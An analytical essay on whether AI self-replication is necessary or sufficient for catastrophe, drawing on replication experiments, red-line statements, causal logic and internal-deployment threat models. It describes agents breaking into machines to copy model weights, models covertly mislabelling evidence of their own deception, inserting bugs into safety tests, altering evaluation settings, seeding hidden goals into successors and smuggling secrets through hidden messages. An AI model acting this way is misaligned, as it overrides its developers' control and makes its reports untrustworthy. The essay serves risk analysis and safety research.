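# Self-replication as neither necessary nor sufficient for AI catastrophe

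## What the claim says and what it is aimed at

In the literature on AI risk, self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on other hardware, by its own actions and without authorisation. Since 2024, groups of scientists and campaigners have proposed treating it as a red line, to be forbidden whatever its benefits. Critics object that self-replication is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI catastrophe. They argue that an AI could do the worst damage from the computers where its developer or customers already run it, and that a system that can copy itself may be able to do little else.

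Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on what counts as copying and as catastrophe, and people use both words loosely.

### What a copy consists of

A large AI model is stored as a file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and each running copy is called an instance. A company that offers a chatbot may run thousands of instances from the same weights at once. Stopping an instance does not delete the file, and a new copy of the file does not run until a person or program loads it.

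Weights alone only turn text into more text. To act in the world, a model also needs a harness, which is the program that passes text to the model and carries out the commands it writes, and a prompt, the written instructions that set its task. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) counted all three as things a replicating agent has to transfer in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Their largest test model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has weights of about 119 gigabytes, roughly one byte for each of its 122 billion numbers. Sending that file takes about sixteen minutes over a one-gigabit connection and more than a day over a slow home line of ten megabits.

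In a typical successful run, the agent logged in to the target machine with credentials it had extracted, checked for disk space and GPUs (the graphics chips that run large models), and sent the weights over. It then installed and started the software that loads a model and answers requests, and sent the new copy a test question. This took 30 to 60 minutes. In a minority of runs, the agent skipped the transfer and downloaded the same weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, though no one had suggested it.

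Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding a server with suitable hardware that an agent can both reach and break into. The 122-billion-parameter model ran on two top-end GPUs, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, and a smaller sibling with 27 billion parameters ran on one older GPU at $1 to $2 an hour. Few servers on the open internet have chips like these, but replicators may not always need them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at household devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes, and a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. They expect a replicator on such devices to take days to double and to be hard to switch off because it has no central point.

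### Five things that people call copying

News stories and policy papers use "copying", "escaping" and "spreading" for events that have little in common beyond a second copy of something.

| What happens | Who does it | Who has agreed to it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system sets up a working copy of itself on other hardware | The AI system | Nobody with the right to agree |
| A developer, customer or government starts more instances | The operator | The operator |
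| Thieves take a model's weights | People | Only the thieves |
| Members of the public download an open-weight model | People | The developer, who published the file |
| A prompt or persona spreads from one model to another | Models, often with people passing the text on | It varies, and the weights stay where they are |

The claim concerns the first row. The second row is authorised deployment, which lets a large developer produce far more instances than any replicator has in an experiment. Much of the critics' case rests on authorised deployment, because an AI system that already has thousands of instances running with permission has less to gain from making an unauthorised copy.

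Theft is easy to confuse with self-exfiltration, in which an AI system moves its own weights out of its developer's computers. Self-exfiltration can be a first step towards self-replication, but weights stored on a server are not a working copy until they are running. Self-replication does not always require exfiltration, because once a developer has published a model's weights, an instance of the model can download them as any member of the public could.

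The spread of prompts differs from the other cases because no model is copied. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues studied pieces of text that lead any model receiving them to write back something close to the original, and found such texts working across different models. An agent whose character is stored in a few short text files can spread similarly by setting up a second agent that calls the same commercial model over the internet. Files that small can be transferred in about a second. But the company that runs the model can still cut both agents off, which it cannot do once the weights are running on somebody else's machine.

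Two cases are borderline. In the first, a person deliberately launches an AI worm, which then breaks into other machines and installs itself there without help. Air and colleagues treat this separately from an AI acting on its own initiative. It still counts as self-replication under the definition above, because the AI does the copying and the machines' owners have not agreed to it, though a person would have set off any catastrophe that followed. In the second case, a model installs a different model. When the same researchers tested Claude and GPT models, which run only on their developers' servers, the agents had no access to their own weights and installed Qwen's instead. This is good evidence that the agents have the skills involved in self-replication, although they did not copy themselves.

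### Catastrophe and loss of control

Catastrophe here means mass death or lasting human disempowerment. An outage that costs companies billions and takes a month to repair does not qualify. This threshold matters especially for the claim that self-replication is not sufficient for catastrophe, because hardly anyone doubts that a self-copying AI could do some harm, given how much ordinary computer worms have done.

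Loss of control, by contrast, is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It adds that the scenarios vary in severity, and that experts disagree about whether the worst of them, including human extinction, are plausible. So people could lose control of an AI system without a catastrophe following. They could also cause a catastrophe while still in control of an AI, by using it to build a weapon.

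In a footnote, the same authors distinguish two forms of loss of control. In *active* loss of control, AI systems undermine human control by their own behaviour, for instance by disabling oversight, hiding what they do or resisting shutdown. In *passive* loss of control, people and institutions come to rely on AI for decisions and other important functions until they no longer steer the outcome, even though no AI system resists them. Self-replication belongs to the active form, where it helps a system keep running after people try to turn it off. It has no obvious role in the passive form, because every instance runs where somebody wanted it to.

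Even for the active form, Bengio and colleagues list replication as only one of seven relevant capabilities, alongside agentic skill, deception, theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want), situational awareness, evasion of oversight and persuasion. They say the list is not exhaustive and report that experts disagree about which combination would be enough. Besides the capabilities, a system would need a propensity to use them harmfully and a deployment that gives it access and opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that models still could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks. Three months later, the agents that Air and colleagues tested avoided those checks by breaking into machines instead, though the researchers had built the machines to be easy targets.

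### How replication became a red line

The idea entered AI safety as something to measure. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, date it to July 2023, when the evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) as a threat model. The report that set it out is by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. On their definition a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

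- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- turn money or other resources into more computing power
- install its weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another

The researchers deliberately left escape from the developer off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still limit the risk if somebody leaked or stole the weights. They built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude models and gave them twelve tasks that the researchers thought were easier than ARA itself. The agents completed only the easiest ones. Without forbidding anything, the researchers argued that measuring and forecasting ARA could inform decisions on security and monitoring, because the risk from a system becomes much harder to bound once it can multiply beyond human control.

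ARA in this sense includes much more than copying, which affects how strong the critics' claim is. Bare self-replication is almost obviously not sufficient for catastrophe, because a program can copy itself and do nothing else. The claim is harder to defend for the full bundle, because a system that earns money, buys hardware and recovers from failure can by definition do things besides copy itself. Later writers have used the term more narrowly. Zhou and Freeman explain ARA as a model deploying and propagating itself without human control, and the table in the *International AI Safety Report* defines it as the ability to create or maintain copies or variants in various circumstances. Neither definition mentions money, so anyone who quotes an argument about ARA has to check which definition its author meant.

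The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, went beyond measuring self-replication and called for forbidding it. It held its second session in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 experts signed the resulting statement, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. The first of the five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that no AI should "be able to copy or improve itself" unless people have expressly approved this and assisted with it. The red line also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so an AI that trained its own successor without permission would cross it even if it never copied itself.

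The words "be able to" make this a prohibition on an ability, so a model that could copy itself but never did would already be over the line. The signatories could have prohibited the act instead, as they did in the next red line, on power seeking, which says that no system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, also describes the replication line as a prohibition on *developing* systems that can replicate autonomously. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a further meeting in Venice in September 2024, would require developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those drawn in Beijing. For the replication line, developers would have to show that a model cannot copy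 itself, which is much harder than showing that it has not tried.

Other authors have worded the line as a ban on an act. The World Economic Forum (2025) gave "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a boundary that AI systems must not cross, and referred to the Beijing statement as a similar concept. The two are less similar than that suggests, as the experiments by Air and colleagues show. In one of them a researcher gave a Qwen model a single prompt, and the model then copied itself across three further machines with no human stepping in. Read by the Beijing wording, a model that can do this is on the wrong side of the line today, and anyone can download it. Read by the Forum's wording, nothing has happened, because the researchers owned or rented every machine and had authorised every copy. (One could reply that their approval satisfies the Beijing exception too. But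 that line is about what a system could do without approval, and the approval contributed nothing to the model's skill.)

The best-known appeal of this kind, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), does not mention replication. Its organisers launched it in September at the United Nations General Assembly, and more than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The signatories ask governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, and leave the choice of lines to later talks. Replication appears only in the accompanying answers to common questions, where one of several examples is a ban on developing and deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without explicit human authorisation. This again forbids the ability, and the organisers blur the difference between ability and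 act by listing the example under AI "behaviors", which they explain as what AI systems can do. The example omits the Beijing requirement of human *assistance*, so it would allow a system to copy itself without help if it had permission. The organisers also stress that the campaign endorses no specific line. Their list of the six areas of risk that came up at every one of their workshops includes loss of control but not replication.

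Neither the IDAIS Beijing statement nor the *Global Call* says that replication is the only way to reach catastrophe, or that it is enough to cause one by itself. The IDAIS statement lists four other red lines beside this one and calls the list non-exhaustive. Critics can fairly object instead to how others use the red line, either to infer that catastrophe is close once a model can copy itself or to infer that a model which cannot is safe to deploy widely.

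## Conceptual analysis: what "necessary" and "sufficient" mean for a risk

Let R stand for "an AI system replicates itself" and C for "an AI catastrophe happens". R is necessary for C if every possible future with a catastrophe also has replication (if C, then R). R is sufficient for C if every possible future with replication also has a catastrophe (if R, then C). The critics deny both claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* explains that in classical logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. The critics therefore need one possible catastrophe without replication and one possible case of replication without a catastrophe.

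Because the statements cover every possible future, a counterexample to either one only has to be coherent, not likely or real. Suppose that a terrorist group makes a lethal virus with a chatbot's help and releases it, killing millions, and no AI system has copied itself. Now suppose that an AI system installs itself on two hundred servers, does nothing else, and is gone once the owners wipe the disks, without anyone dying. Both cases are coherent, so on a strict reading the critics are right that self-replication is neither necessary nor sufficient for catastrophe, and no research is needed to show it.

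### Why the strict reading settles little

Hardly any single factor is necessary or sufficient for an outcome. *Quantifying degrees of necessity and of sufficiency in cause‐effect relationships* (Gleiss and Schemper, 2019) uses figures on 12,664 Swedish men followed for 33 years. Of the 213 who died of lung cancer, 36 had never smoked, so smoking is not necessary for death from lung cancer. Smoking is not sufficient either, because 4,331 of the 4,508 men who had smoked did not die of lung cancer. Yet *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* (Jha, 2020) attributes about 90% of lung cancer deaths in high-income countries to smoking, and calls it an important cause while granting that it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

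Jung (2021), in *A Legal and Epidemiological Consideration of the Causal Relationship*, describes how tobacco companies have argued in court that smoking has no one-to-one link with lung cancer, because many long-term smokers never get the disease and some patients never smoked. Jung replies that no single cause could meet that standard, and that most non-infectious diseases have no necessary condition. Some infectious diseases do have one. Nobody gets tuberculosis without the bacterium, although a large part of the South Korean population carries it and very few carriers fall ill.

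So a defender of the red line can concede the strict claim without weakening their case, and at least one does. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, an online post, calls for a very quick response, but when it asks whether people should expect to die because of AI systems capable of ARA, it answers "No, not necessarily right away." The post's concern is later generations of replicators, after natural selection has favoured the copies best at preserving themselves.

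### Copying as one part of a sufficient set

People can call something a cause even if it was neither necessary nor sufficient for its effect. In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher Mackie (1965) gives the example of a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. They know that the short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. Nor was it sufficient, since it would not have started the fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. When they blame the short circuit, they mean that it was enough together with the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler, and that those two conditions would not have been enough without it.

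Mackie called a factor of this kind an INUS condition: an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a set of conditions that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result P when

(A and X) or Y

is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient by itself. Here X is the rest of the set that contains A, and Y covers every other set that would produce the same result.

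In the AI case, A is copying and P is a catastrophe. X could be hostile aims, enough offensive skill to do great damage, and, like the missing sprinkler, the lack of any defence that could find and wipe the copies. Y is the other routes to catastrophe, such as the terrorist group with its virus. If these conditions are right, copying is neither necessary nor sufficient for catastrophe but is still a cause of it, in the same sense that the short circuit caused the fire.

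Critics would have a stronger objection than their usual one if they could show that copying is redundant. The formula requires that X not be sufficient by itself. If an AI system with hostile aims and enough offensive skill could cause a catastrophe from its developer's own servers, copying would add nothing to the set and would not be an INUS condition through this route.

A defender has to name something that copying supplies and the rest of the set lacks. The usual candidate is survival. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, claims that once an AI system can replicate reliably, it is useless to shut down servers or monitor the requests that reach a developer's machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious. It says that a loss of control would require capabilities related to persistence, and gives two examples: replication, and offensive capability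 that deters people from trying to regain control. On this view, persistence may well be necessary, but a system that can deter its operators can persist without copying itself. Copying matters most where operators would notice an attack in time, would try to stop it, and could do so by switching off their own machines.

How often that is true depends on which circumstances one considers. A causal statement is always relative to what Mackie calls a *causal field*, the range of cases within which the cause is supposed to make the difference. A dose of radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer this year and not earlier, but it cannot explain why he developed it when other men who received the same dose did not.

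Some disagreements about replication seem to be about which outcomes are being considered. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of eight properties, including autonomous replication, that they say threat models identify "as necessary for loss of control". They leave out passive loss of control and concentrate on systems that seek power and resist correction. Such a system arguably needs some way to outlast a shutdown, but this is plainly not a requirement for all AI catastrophes.

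Even for loss of control, calling all eight of the properties listed by Uuk and colleagues "necessary" is probably too strong. They define loss of control as a state in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, and a system can reach that state while running only on its developers' computers. One of the eight properties is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend, and some systems could probably escape control without doing that. Elsewhere in the paper, Uuk and colleagues write that the properties "contribute to" loss of control. That wording fits an INUS condition and leaves open how the properties combine, which they say they do not model.

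Another of Mackie's cases shows the limit of his analysis for policy. Smith and Jones commit a crime, but the head of their criminal organisation would have sent somebody else if they had stayed at home. Mackie still counts their actions as the cause, even though arresting them beforehand would not have prevented the crime. If an AI system attacks from its copies and would otherwise have attacked from its developer's servers, its copying likewise causes the catastrophe, but blocking the copying would not have prevented it.

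### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

To find out how often blocking would help, one has to replace the yes-or-no question with a matter of degree. The computer scientist Judea Pearl did this in 1999 with two quantities, and Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how far data can pin them down. In the letters used above, the probability of necessity (PN) is

PN = P(no C if R were prevented, given that R and C both occurred)

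In what share of the futures where an AI system replicated and a catastrophe followed would stopping the replication have prevented the catastrophe? Courts ask the same kind of question when they try to decide whether a patient would have stayed healthy without an exposure.

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is

PS = P(C if R were added, given that neither R nor C occurred)

The next question is about futures with neither self-replication nor catastrophe. In what share of them would self-replication have caused a catastrophe? A health official asks the same kind of question when estimating how many people who have so far avoided both a chemical and a disease would develop the disease if exposed to the chemical.

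Pearl's quantities differ from the strict conditions in more than degree. PN can be 100% even if replication is not strictly necessary, because PN covers only futures in which replication and catastrophe both occur. Every catastrophe in those futures might depend on replication, while catastrophes in other futures happen without it.

### A thousand invented futures

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose replication occurs in 400 of 1,000 equally likely futures, catastrophe in 50, and both in 30. Suppose also that blocking replication would have prevented 12 of those 30 catastrophes, and the other 18 would have happened some other way. The table compares the results with the Swedish smoking figures from Gleiss and Schemper.

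| Measure | Meaning | Invented futures | Swedish men and smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the bad outcomes in which the factor was present | 30 of 50, or 60% | 177 of 213, or 83% |
| Predictive value | Risk where the factor is present | 30 of 400, or 7.5% | 177 of 4,508, or 3.9% |
| Risk without the factor | Risk where it is absent | 20 of 600, or 3.3% | 36 of 8,156, or 0.4% |
| Probability of necessity | Share of the bad outcomes with the factor that depended on it | 12 of 30, or 40% | 89% |
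| Preventable share | Share of all the bad outcomes that removing the factor would have averted | 12 of 50, or 24% | 74% |

The last two smoking figures assume that the smokers would otherwise have had the same risk as the men who never smoked.

Low predictive value is normal when the outcome is rare, so replication could still matter a lot even though its predictive value is 7.5% and 370 of the 400 futures with replication turn out all right. The smokers' figure is even lower, at 3.9%, yet on that assumption about three quarters of the lung cancer deaths would not have happened if none of the men had smoked. Replication's low predictive value refutes the idea that catastrophe is close once a model has copied itself, but it doesn't show how much blocking replication would achieve.

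Coverage can also overstate the share of catastrophes that a perfect block on replication would prevent. That share is coverage multiplied by PN. Here, replication occurs in 60% of catastrophes and PN is 40%, so a perfect block would prevent 24% of them.

PN is the hard number to get. The obvious method is to compare the risk with and without replication. Tian and Pearl show that this works on two assumptions: that the two groups of futures are otherwise alike, and that replication never prevents a catastrophe. Then

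PN = (P(C given R) − P(C given no R)) / P(C given R)

With the invented numbers this gives 56%, but the example fixed PN at 40%. The two figures differ because of confounding. Something other than replication, perhaps more capable systems or poorer security, also makes the 400 futures with replication more dangerous. Without replication, 18 catastrophes would still occur in those futures, a risk of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% in the other 600.

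If one knows how many catastrophes would happen with replication blocked everywhere, a second formula from Tian and Pearl allows for the confounding:

PN = (P(C) − P(C if R were prevented everywhere)) / P(R and C)

In the example, 38 catastrophes would remain in the 1,000 futures without replication, made up of the 20 that never involved it and the 18 that would have happened anyway. So PN is (5% − 3.8%) / 3%, which gives the correct 40%. The correction can change a verdict. Courts have often held a defendant responsible when an exposure more than doubles the risk, because PN is then above one half if there is no confounding. Replication would pass that test in the example because it multiplies the risk by 2.25, even though 18 of the 30 catastrophes that involved it did not depend on it.

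In practice, nobody will know the figure of 38. As Tian and Pearl prove, the counts alone (400, 50 and 30) are consistent with any PN from 0 to 100%, and therefore with any preventable share from 0 to 60%. Medical researchers narrow such ranges with experiments, but nobody can run a trial with catastrophe as the outcome. Any estimate of PN for replication must rest on reasoning about how a catastrophe would unfold, so threat models and written scenarios matter a great deal to this dispute.

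Calculating PS requires another assumption, because the example doesn't specify what replication would have done in the 580 futures that had neither replication nor catastrophe. In the 400 futures with replication, it accounts for 12 catastrophes, or three percentage points of risk. If it added as much risk to the other 600 futures, it would cause 18 more catastrophes, all among the 580, and PS would be about 3%, far short of sufficiency.

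Preventable shares for different factors do not have to add up to 100%. Jha considers 100 smokers who had worked with asbestos and died of lung cancer. Ninety of the deaths would not have happened without the smoking, and ninety would not have happened without the asbestos. The shares add up to 180% because most of the deaths required both exposures and are counted twice. Similarly, evidence that hostile aims lie behind nearly every AI catastrophe would not show that replication is unimportant, since removing either factor prevents a catastrophe that requires both. Because of this overlap, adding the two shares does not give the share of catastrophes that removing both factors would prevent.

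### Cause, warning sign and trigger for rules

People treat replication as a possible cause of catastrophe, as a warning sign that catastrophe has become more likely, and as a trigger for stricter rules. Someone who says that replication is neither necessary nor sufficient may be denying any of these roles, and each denial needs different arguments.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the sentence "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar" to distinguish causes from signs. Lambert may be such a lively speaker that he makes any seminar good, so his presence is a reason *why* it was good. Or he may say little but have a knack for picking good seminars. Then his presence is only a reason for *thinking* that it was good, and the seminar would still have been good without him.

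Mackie's formula does not reliably separate the two, as he recognised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) recounts his example of factory hooters in Manchester that sound at five o'clock, just before workers in London go home. With suitable background conditions, the hooters count as an INUS condition of the Londoners' leaving. Mackie's remedy, roughly, was to ask whether somebody could have prevented the effect by preventing the supposed cause, and silencing the hooters would not have kept the Londoners at work.

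Like the Manchester hooter, replication could predict an outcome without causing it. A system that can break into servers and install itself there has skills that are useful for other attacks, and those skills might lead to catastrophe whether or not it copies itself. Suppose that, in the example, blocking replication would have averted none of the 30 catastrophes. PN and the preventable share would drop to zero, but the predictive value would stay at 7.5%, so an observer who learned that replication had occurred should still raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 7.5%.

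Conversely, a cause can be a poor warning sign. If replication occurred in all 1,000 futures, every one of the 50 catastrophes might depend on it, but seeing it would not help an observer work out which future they were in. A cause that occurs only an hour before the disaster also gives little warning.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats replication mainly as a warning sign. It lists autonomous replication, along with resistance to shutdown, among the "precursor capabilities" that researchers can track. It treats results on them as evidence about components, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. The sign here is an *ability*, whereas the example above counts occurrences, so its predictive value would need a separate estimate. A critic of this use of replication has to show that the ability is weak evidence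 of danger, or that some other measurement is a better predictor. The fact that an AI system could do great harm without copying itself doesn't establish either.

A trigger for rules must also be practical to use. People must be able to check for it, agree on whether it is present, and find it early enough to act. In medicine, smoking history meets these requirements. According to *Prediction models for early detection and diagnosis of lung cancer*, England is introducing lung scans for people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked and whose estimated risk is above a set level, which in one version is 2.5% over five years. Trials of scanning smokers found 16% fewer lung cancer deaths. The scans do this without reducing smoking, and almost everyone at the threshold will not get lung cancer in the next five years.

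How much such a trigger misses varies from place to place. People who never smoked make up 21% of lung cancer patients in the United Kingdom and 87% of female patients in China, so the English rule would be nearly useless for Chinese women. A rule that applies only when an AI system replicates would miss 20 of the 50 invented catastrophes. This gap justifies adding other triggers but is a poor reason to drop this one. A developer also should not treat a model's failure to replicate as permission to deploy it widely, because the risk without replication is still 3.3% in the example.

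The critics' central argument is that an AI system could do its worst damage from machines where it already runs with permission. This can greatly lower PN, because the system could then reach the same result even if replication failed. The argument can also expose gaps in a trigger, but it gives no reason to ignore replication as a warning sign. An argument that laboratories cannot test for replication reliably weakens the trigger and any warning that depends on the tests, but does not change PN. Even agreement on a preventable share of 24% would not settle whether a ban's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

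## Threat models: harm from AI that never leaves its developer

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could happen. Critics of the replication red line are most concerned with the threat model involving internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a primer from the research organisation Apollo Research, gives a reason to start threat models inside the company: the most advanced systems exist there first, and competition may lead developers to keep some of them there for good. For example, Axios reported in August 2026 that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its top-of-the-line model (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

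### From assistant to trusted researcher

This route to harm begins with the ordinary work an AI does for its developer. According to a news item carried by Webull, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its model Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. It also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) relays a critic's complaint that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, regards as ordinary business.

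OpenAI gave more detailed figures in November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Its staff give research tasks to AI agents. In October, the agents finished without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. These figures measure useful work, and agents that fail about half of their two-to-four-hour tasks are still some way from being able to run a laboratory.

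This work requires many instances, and the company starts them. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. The largest model in Air and colleagues' replication experiments needed two GPUs, which together cost $120 to $192 a day to rent, so $2,400 would pay for at least a dozen such replicas running round the clock. A system that its developer already runs at this scale gains little computing power by copying itself.

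Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains why the company expects a substantial part of the risk from sabotage by its models to come from its own use of them. Models tend to get their most powerful permissions first inside the company, where they are also close to large amounts of computing power and most likely to face questions about their own survival. Sabotage there could also do the most to change the course of AI development. Anthropic was already using Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, for model training, security and safeguards, sometimes with no human operator.

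The danger depends on how much of the models' work staff check. Anthropic considers serious harm very unlikely if models cannot reliably do complex technical work and people review everything they produce. It considers such harm "highly plausible" if models routinely carry out large projects with very little oversight, as senior technical employees do, though it adds that the likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. Copying itself does not help a system gain this kind of trust, because the permissions belong to the instance the company deployed, and a copy on an outside server would have none of them.

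### Sabotaging the tests

Useful work becomes dangerous if the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Hubinger (2024), in *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, describes how such a model, with roughly human ability, could keep its developers from discovering this. He thinks most direct risk of a takeover comes from later, more intelligent models, but that things will probably have gone wrong earlier, around the time when AI starts doing most of the research on alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend.

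In his first scenario a fictional company, MAGMA, lets a model run machine-learning experiments. Staff approve each action but take no other precautions against sabotage. The model recognises some of the experiments as tests for its own misalignment. When the company has it label the internal features of a neural network, it mislabels any that relate to its own deception. It does this on every pass and does not flag the false labels when MAGMA asks it to check the work. When it writes honeypots, which are test situations that tempt a model to misbehave, it makes sure that it will recognise them later. It adds bugs that make safety experiments look more successful than they were. MAGMA finds some of the bugs and takes them for honest mistakes.

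Hubinger lists the abilities a model would need for this: understanding its own situation, planning, following the plan consistently across many instances, and avoiding suspicion. Replication is not among them. He points out that the instances may not even need to communicate, because they all run the same model and so each can work out what the others will do.

There is some evidence that models behave like this in artificial settings. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran high-stakes simulations in which leading models covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. According to OpenAI, five of its agents changed evaluation settings on the company's research computers in July 2026. Neither case comes close to a consistent plan carried out over months.

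One reader of Hubinger's essay asked why anyone would give an untrusted model such responsibility without oversight, and another expected staff to catch the first clumsy attempt. Hubinger thinks a company could probably recover from any single act of sabotage if someone found evidence of it. In February 2026, Anthropic similarly argued that Claude did no critical part of the company's research without frequent human participation, so deliberately bad work by the model could probably at most quadruple the time needed for a given experiment or safeguard. Anthropic expected this protection to weaken as it automated more of its safety research.

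These are good reasons to doubt that sabotage would succeed, but they do not show that self-replication would help, because a copy outside the developer cannot mislabel the results of an experiment it is not running.

### Shaping the next model

A model that helps build its successor can try to pass on its goals. Anthropic considers two ways Claude could do this. It could hide weaknesses in the company's code that later models would find more easily than people would, or it could slip examples into training data that give the next model a particular goal. The second method requires enough examples to change the new model, but they must be few and subtle enough that nobody notices them. In February the company ran automatic filters over much, but not all, of its training data.

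For a system that acts to preserve its goals, passing them to a successor has clear advantages over copying itself. The successor is more capable, and the company pays to train and deploy it. It also falls outside the usual definition of self-replication, since its weights are new and the company authorised the training run. Even the Beijing statement, which forbids AI systems to create others of similar ability without human approval and assistance, would be hard to apply to this case, because people did approve and assist without knowing about the hidden goal.

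Stix and colleagues argue that automated research would also speed up the succession. Each model would help to build a better one, which would take over the research, and staff would have less and less time to test each model before it started work. They illustrate the pace with a calculation. Suppose that algorithms now improve threefold a year, so that after a year the same performance takes a third of the computing power, and that an automated researcher raises this to ninefold. The time *t* that it then takes to make a year's worth of the old progress is given by

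9^t = 3, so t = 0.5 years

This doubles the rate of exponential progress, though they call it a tripling. A researcher working three times as fast would produce a 27-fold improvement each year and finish a year's work in four months. According to Anthropic, its research had not even doubled in speed by August 2026.

METR was less comfortable about how close the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors.

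### Gaining power on the company's computers

The first of two scenarios described by Stix and colleagues ends in a loss of control. A company tells a highly capable system to improve AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, and the impressed developers give it harder problems and more autonomy. It then meets obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal, and training rewards it whenever it quietly works around one and gets results. Eventually it seeks power mainly as an end in itself. It gains access to computing power, data centres, other agents and its own successors, and it could covertly take control of the company. Stix and colleagues suggest that it might then attack critical infrastructure in many countries.

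Stix and colleagues mention self-copying only briefly. They list "concealed copies of itself" as one of several ways the system could entrench itself, alongside altering its own training and the company's monitoring, and they imagine that it might secretly research how to exfiltrate itself. The scenario would end the same way without either. By the time the developers discover what has happened, millions of copies may be at work across the company and its partners, and the company could still know where every one of them is running.

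Stix and colleagues do not show how the cyberattacks in this scenario would lead to mass death or lasting disempowerment. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its own threat model, whose pathways stop at conditions that make a later catastrophe more likely. These threat models therefore make a better case that people could lose control of an AI without self-replication than that a catastrophe would follow. But an escaped copy would also have to get from loss of control to catastrophe, probably with far fewer computers.

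### When people hold the power

Apollo's second scenario can happen even if every AI system does what it is told. A company automates its research and pulls far ahead of its competitors, and regulators cannot keep up. The company's progress comes mostly from better software, so outsiders do not see new data centres that might have alerted them. Its AI workforce can run without breaks, and the company can train it not to strike.

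Stix and colleagues then imagine an executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next system. The group may start with harmless projects and drift toward seizing power, or may have planned to seize it from the beginning. A traditional coup requires many people, any of whom might refuse or talk. A group with a sufficiently capable AI could need far fewer, and could use the system to produce propaganda, find people's psychological weaknesses and plan complicated operations. Stix and colleagues also consider a slower version in which governments come to depend on a company's AI for strategic decisions and nobody intends to seize power.

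If such a group took over a state and could not be removed, that would arguably be a catastrophe because it would lastingly disempower humans, even though a few would benefit. The system would not need to self-replicate, since its principals want it to run and can start as many instances as their computers will hold. Even a perfect block on unauthorised copying would therefore not affect this scenario.

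### What leaves the building in Hubinger's account

In Hubinger's second scenario, MAGMA's model leaks US government secrets without its weights being moved. The model has become a standard office assistant, including in the US government, and has developed a goal of helping China at the expense of the United States. One instance does poor work until an official gives it secret information that it claims to need. It has no general internet access, so it hides the information in a message to an instance used by the official's colleague, which does have access. That instance posts the information where other instances are likely to look, and one of them passes it to an instance working for the Chinese government. The plan depends on customers in both countries having already installed the model.

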